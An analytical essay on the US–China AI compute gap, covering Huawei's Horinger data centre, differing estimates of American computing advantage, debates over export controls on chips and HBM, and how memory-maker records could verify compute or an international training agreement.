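Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100e. The estimate is based on satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips. Capacity was 19,000 H100e in June 2025 and reached its current level in August 2026, when another building began operating. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

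*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) compares Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, roughly as much computing power as all the accelerators that Chinese companies will make in 2026.

Electricity does not explain the difference, because China has plenty of it. Horinger's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with less than 1.3 kilowatts per chip for an eight-chip H200 server. Huawei can accept the higher consumption, but it needs more accelerators to fill more buildings. Epoch AI believes the site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, so the largest part of its capacity probably depends on Korean memory that China obtained before the ban or by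 getting around it.

Horinger alone is a poor basis for estimating China's total computing power, because Chinese cloud companies may have larger sites that analysts have not found, and many of the best chips they use are abroad. It is better evidence of how fast Huawei can build a large site with its own accelerators.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Published estimates of the American lead in computing power range from about 6:1 to 200:1, mainly because they compare different things. The Institute for Progress compared the computing power each country would obtain in 2026 if the United States banned all exports and there were no smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the chips installed in the United States with all the chips Chinese firms can use, including rented ones.

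| Comparison | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2026 output and Huawei's with Chinese HBM only | 200 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power obtained in 2026 without exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 | Institute for Progress |
| Nvidia's 2026 output and Huawei's with all its memory | 26 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power for training | 16 to 1 | ServerNews |
| Chips installed in the US and all those available to Chinese firms, 2027 | 6 or 7 to 1 | Rhodium Group |

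Unit counts make China look much stronger. According to IDC figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to customers in China in the first half of 2026, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Almost none of Nvidia's can have been H200s, because substantial deliveries of those began only in August. They were probably weaker products, which a unit count weights the same as the strongest chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes the contrast between how many chips Chinese companies buy from domestic suppliers and which chips they use for their most demanding work.

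Data-centre power also overstates Chinese capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that data centres have 24 gigawatts of power in China and 56 in the United States, which would give China 30% of the two countries' total. But at Horinger's efficiency, the 3.5 million H100e that Chinese companies probably have in China would need only about 7 gigawatts. Either many Chinese data centres are still partly empty or contain other equipment, or the chip estimates leave out many chips.

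Installed chips may also stand idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were short of advanced accelerators while some of their weaker ones went unused. It attributes the idle chips to incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between supply and demand. A total in H100 equivalents (H100e) counts both the advanced and the weaker chips as if they ran at full speed.

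### The case for denying parts

The case for denying China chips depends on how many chips AI training will need. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors, and that training a leading model could take millions of chips by 2030, compared with about 25,000 for GPT-4. If so, a country with good engineers but few accelerators would fall further behind as models grew.

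Rhodium Group counts the AI company Anthropic among the supporters of strict controls. These supporters believe the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, and their argument has become more urgent as AI does more of the work of building its successors. Anthropic also wants limits on the speed of AI development, but thinks the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

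The production model supports part of this case. With unrestricted HBM and enough packaging, Huawei could make 1.17 million 950DTs instead of the 320,000 it can make with Chinese and smuggled stacks. The market also shows signs of scarcity. According to TrendForce, the price of an Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei postponed sales abroad because it could not meet demand at home. But memory is expensive everywhere, so the controls are not the only reason for the higher prices.

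Some supporters overstate how far Huawei trails Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match what Nvidia ships in 2026. The Council more plausibly estimated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

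Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of Huawei's 2026 production, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s. The upper figure is about 370,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. Such disagreements make little difference to the present lead, but they do affect estimates of how much of Huawei's growth the controls have prevented.

Denying parts also has a limited effect on Chinese computing power, because smuggled and rented accelerators together probably provide more of it than Chinese companies add through domestic production in 2026. A Chinese company that cannot get HBM for an Ascend may still rent a better Nvidia chip in Malaysia, within the limits of the November rule. Rhodium Group thinks any coherent policy, strict or permissive, must first close the smuggling and rental routes.

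In its scenarios, the United States would double its 2027 lead over China from 6:1 to 12:1 by restricting rentals, stopping smuggling and withdrawing H200 licences. By 2030 the lead would reach 17:1 if Chinese chip production rose slowly, but fall to 5:1 if it rose quickly. These restrictions would therefore preserve the lead longest if they also limited China's access to chipmaking tools, which partly determine how fast its factories can grow.

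### The case for selling

Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and that restrictions push them towards domestic suppliers. Sales also pay for research. Nvidia's H20 sales to China were worth billions of dollars a quarter before the US government stopped them.

The best evidence that China still depends on foreign chips is that its developers struggle to train models on domestic ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

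But this dependence gives Washington leverage only if Beijing accepts being dependent, and a government that expects a seller to use supply as leverage has good reason to limit its purchases. Beijing withheld import approval for most of the H200s its companies could have bought in 2026, though the companies wanted them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the assumption that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to American technology, and China's reaction to the H200 supports that criticism.

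The argument is weaker still for HBM, because memory sold separately helps Huawei sell an alternative to Nvidia's accelerators, whereas an H200 ties its buyer to Nvidia's software. Korean memory makers would gain revenue, and Chinese designers would depend on them for a while, but more Chinese developers would learn to use Huawei's Ascend accelerators. If leverage is the aim, selling finished American accelerators makes more sense than selling the memory for Chinese ones.

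Sales would also narrow the American lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that approving the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China, would reduce the American advantage in newly acquired computing power from 31:1 to less than 4:1. In Rhodium Group's permissive scenario, Chinese companies get American computing power through US cloud companies, and the lead falls from 7:1 in 2027 to between 3:1 and 5:1 in 2030. The cloud companies could at least see some of their customers' activity and cut off access, which they cannot do with an H200 installed in China.

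The two scenarios vary both export policy and Chinese growth, so they don't cleanly isolate the effect of policy. The US lead over China in 2030 is 5 to 1 under strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth, and also under permissive sales with slow growth. Sales could reduce the US lead only slightly if they slowed China's investment in its own chips, as Huang argues, but Beijing has kept funding domestic production under both looser and tighter controls.

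### Controlling only HBM and advanced logic

BIS takes the clearest middle position, restricting HBM and advanced logic chips but leaving ordinary memory mostly unrestricted. Samsung and SK Hynix benefit because they keep a large legal market for ordinary memory in China.

Half of Huawei's planned accelerators for 2026, the 950PRs, appear to use a kind of memory that BIS does not restrict. A ban on ordinary memory would probably not stop Huawei from making them, because CXMT could supply enough. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 units need 96,000 terabytes. CXMT's 9% share of third-quarter DRAM revenue implies that it produces about 4.7 million terabytes a year, so Huawei would need about 2% of its output.

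Servers with 0.75 terabytes of DRAM per accelerator would need about 1.1 million terabytes for 1.5 million Ascends, or 24% of CXMT's annual output. CXMT could supply that by diverting memory from phone and PC makers. A ban on Korean DRAM would therefore raise costs across Chinese industry but would probably not reduce the number of AI accelerators much in the long run.

HBM and advanced logic differ from memory such as DDR5 because China cannot yet make enough HBM or match TSMC's advanced logic. In the production model, an extra HBM stack lets Huawei make more accelerators until packaging or logic runs out, but an extra DDR5 module does not. This is a good reason to concentrate enforcement on a few parts, which also costs allied suppliers less and gives CXMT fewer customers shielded from foreign competition.

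However, as long as designers can build useful accelerators around ordinary memory, the HBM control shifts Chinese production towards chips for reading prompts instead of stopping it. New kinds of models that need less memory bandwidth would make these accelerators more useful. Limiting Chinese computing power would then depend more on controls on logic dies and the tools for making them.

Epoch AI also found that current export controls don't cover most of the tools for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly through copper pads. Huawei plans to use the technique to stack logic dies in its Ascend accelerators from 2030. Restrictions on advanced logic may therefore lose some of their effect in the next decade if these tools remain uncontrolled.

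### What Chinese models reveal about the controls

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind, although the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training. If the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year, a sixteenfold difference would equal 21 to 24 months of growth.

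This comparison shows that Chinese companies have made strong models despite the controls, but not that computing power is unimportant or that the controls had no effect. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips. Companies can also use their shares of the national totals very differently. A laboratory that puts most of its accelerators into one training run may make a model nearly as good as one from an American competitor that spreads many more across research, training and paying customers.

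Distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers, also narrows the gap. It can save much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report comes from Republican chairmen who want tougher rules, but the Institute for Progress also names distillation as a key factor. Beijing rejects American accusations of malicious distillation.

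After the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. A model that a Chinese company trains on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia is little evidence of what Chinese hardware can do. It also doesn't show that a ban on exports to China failed, since the chips never went there.

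Money limits Chinese laboratories as well. Brookings contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with Microsoft's capital spending of about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer accelerators than their American competitors.

The lag may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls, immature Chinese hardware and a crackdown on distillation. The rule of 19 November cannot explain a lag in models that companies trained before it took effect. Its effect would be clearer if Chinese laboratories released their next large models later, or restricted access to them because they lacked the capacity to serve users.

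Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. Training a leading model entirely on accelerators with Chinese logic and memory would be stronger evidence that Chinese chips can replace allied ones than a high benchmark score, but it would not show how much more the training had cost.

### Supplier records as a way to see computing power

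Governments can also use suppliers to learn where companies are building computing power, even if they don't want to restrict it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM, so their records can be used to estimate the maximum number of accelerators that other companies can make with it. Each memory maker knows who first bought its HBM. The packager knows which accelerators contain it, the accelerator company knows which server maker bought them, and the server maker knows where it delivered the servers. To trace HBM through this chain, an inspector would need to match the companies' records by serial number.

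According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found about 86,000. By comparing the two figures, investigators can see that about 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, which they could not have learned from import records or site visits alone. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China.

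Outsiders can do some of this without access to company files. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities. Toolmakers' accounts are also useful. Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, which Epoch AI treats as a noisy sign of Chinese investment in advanced packaging. If a ban ended such sales, outsiders would lose this evidence.

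Parts records would have to be very accurate to reveal a single data centre. Horinger's 81,000 H100e need about 820,000 HBM stacks if its accelerators are 910Bs and 910Cs. That is roughly half a percent of the 120 to 180 million stacks Samsung and SK Hynix sell a year at the rates estimated for the third quarter. BIS's rule for weaker HBM allows up to 1% of stacks to go missing in the shipments it covers. The same tolerance across world trade would leave enough stacks unaccounted for to supply about two sites of Horinger's size.

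Regulators would therefore need other evidence. Satellite images can show new buildings and cooling towers, electricity records can show whether those facilities are running, and cloud companies can identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for customer checks at cloud companies because the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use American chips without them. These checks would also identify users who rent chips and never appear in a parts supplier's records.

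Suppliers would resist sharing all their data. When the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for supply-chain data in 2021, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC replied but withheld confidential customer details. An inspectorate could ask for encrypted records and open them only after finding a discrepancy, but it would still have to convince companies that competitors could not see their sales.

### Memory makers as checkpoints in an agreement

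The same records could help verify an international agreement, such as a limit on the largest training runs. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would use the snapshots to check the developer's account of the run. The plan also requires supply-chain monitoring, because a developer could otherwise train on undeclared chips.

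Allied memory makers could provide part of that monitoring. The United States and China would declare their large data centres and stocks of accelerators. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would report each HBM shipment to an inspectorate, which would compare the number of stacks shipped with the accelerators that designers reported and the chips installed at declared sites. If many stacks were unaccounted for, inspectors could ask for a visit, and the memory makers could pause deliveries until they had an explanation.

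China would need a reason to join the agreement. One option would be to give Chinese designers legal access to Korean HBM if they report where they use it. Deliveries would need monthly limits, because otherwise a country could build up a reserve under the agreement and then leave it. Chinese buyers showed in December 2024 that they could stockpile a large amount of memory in a few weeks.

Current policy works against this kind of exchange. Legal sales of loose HBM to Chinese designers have almost stopped, so Korean companies' records now contain little information about new Chinese accelerators. In the terms of Farrell and Newman's theory of interdependence, Washington has used the chokepoint and lost much of its ability to monitor China through these sales. It may consider the delay worth that loss, but it cannot monitor China through sales of a part it fully denies.

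Mistrust would also be an obstacle. Beijing may not accept Korean companies as neutral checkpoints, because SK Hynix must follow US export rules and American troops are stationed in South Korea. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied building any backdoor into its products. Washington would have little trust in shipment records from CXMT. Both governments might accept inspectors drawn from the two sides and from countries outside the dispute, but the inspectors would need access to factories that each government regards as strategic.

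Korean records would gradually become less useful as Chinese companies replaced foreign HBM with their own, even if both sides trusted the records. Chips with foreign HBM account for 43% of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 production. Without the stockpiled and smuggled memory in the 910Cs, the share would be about 7.5%. Sales and service records from foreign toolmakers could still help inspectors estimate how much HBM CXMT can make, until Chinese machines replace those tools too. An agreement that relied on allied suppliers would have to start while Chinese companies still needed them, or include inspections of CXMT's own plants from the beginning.
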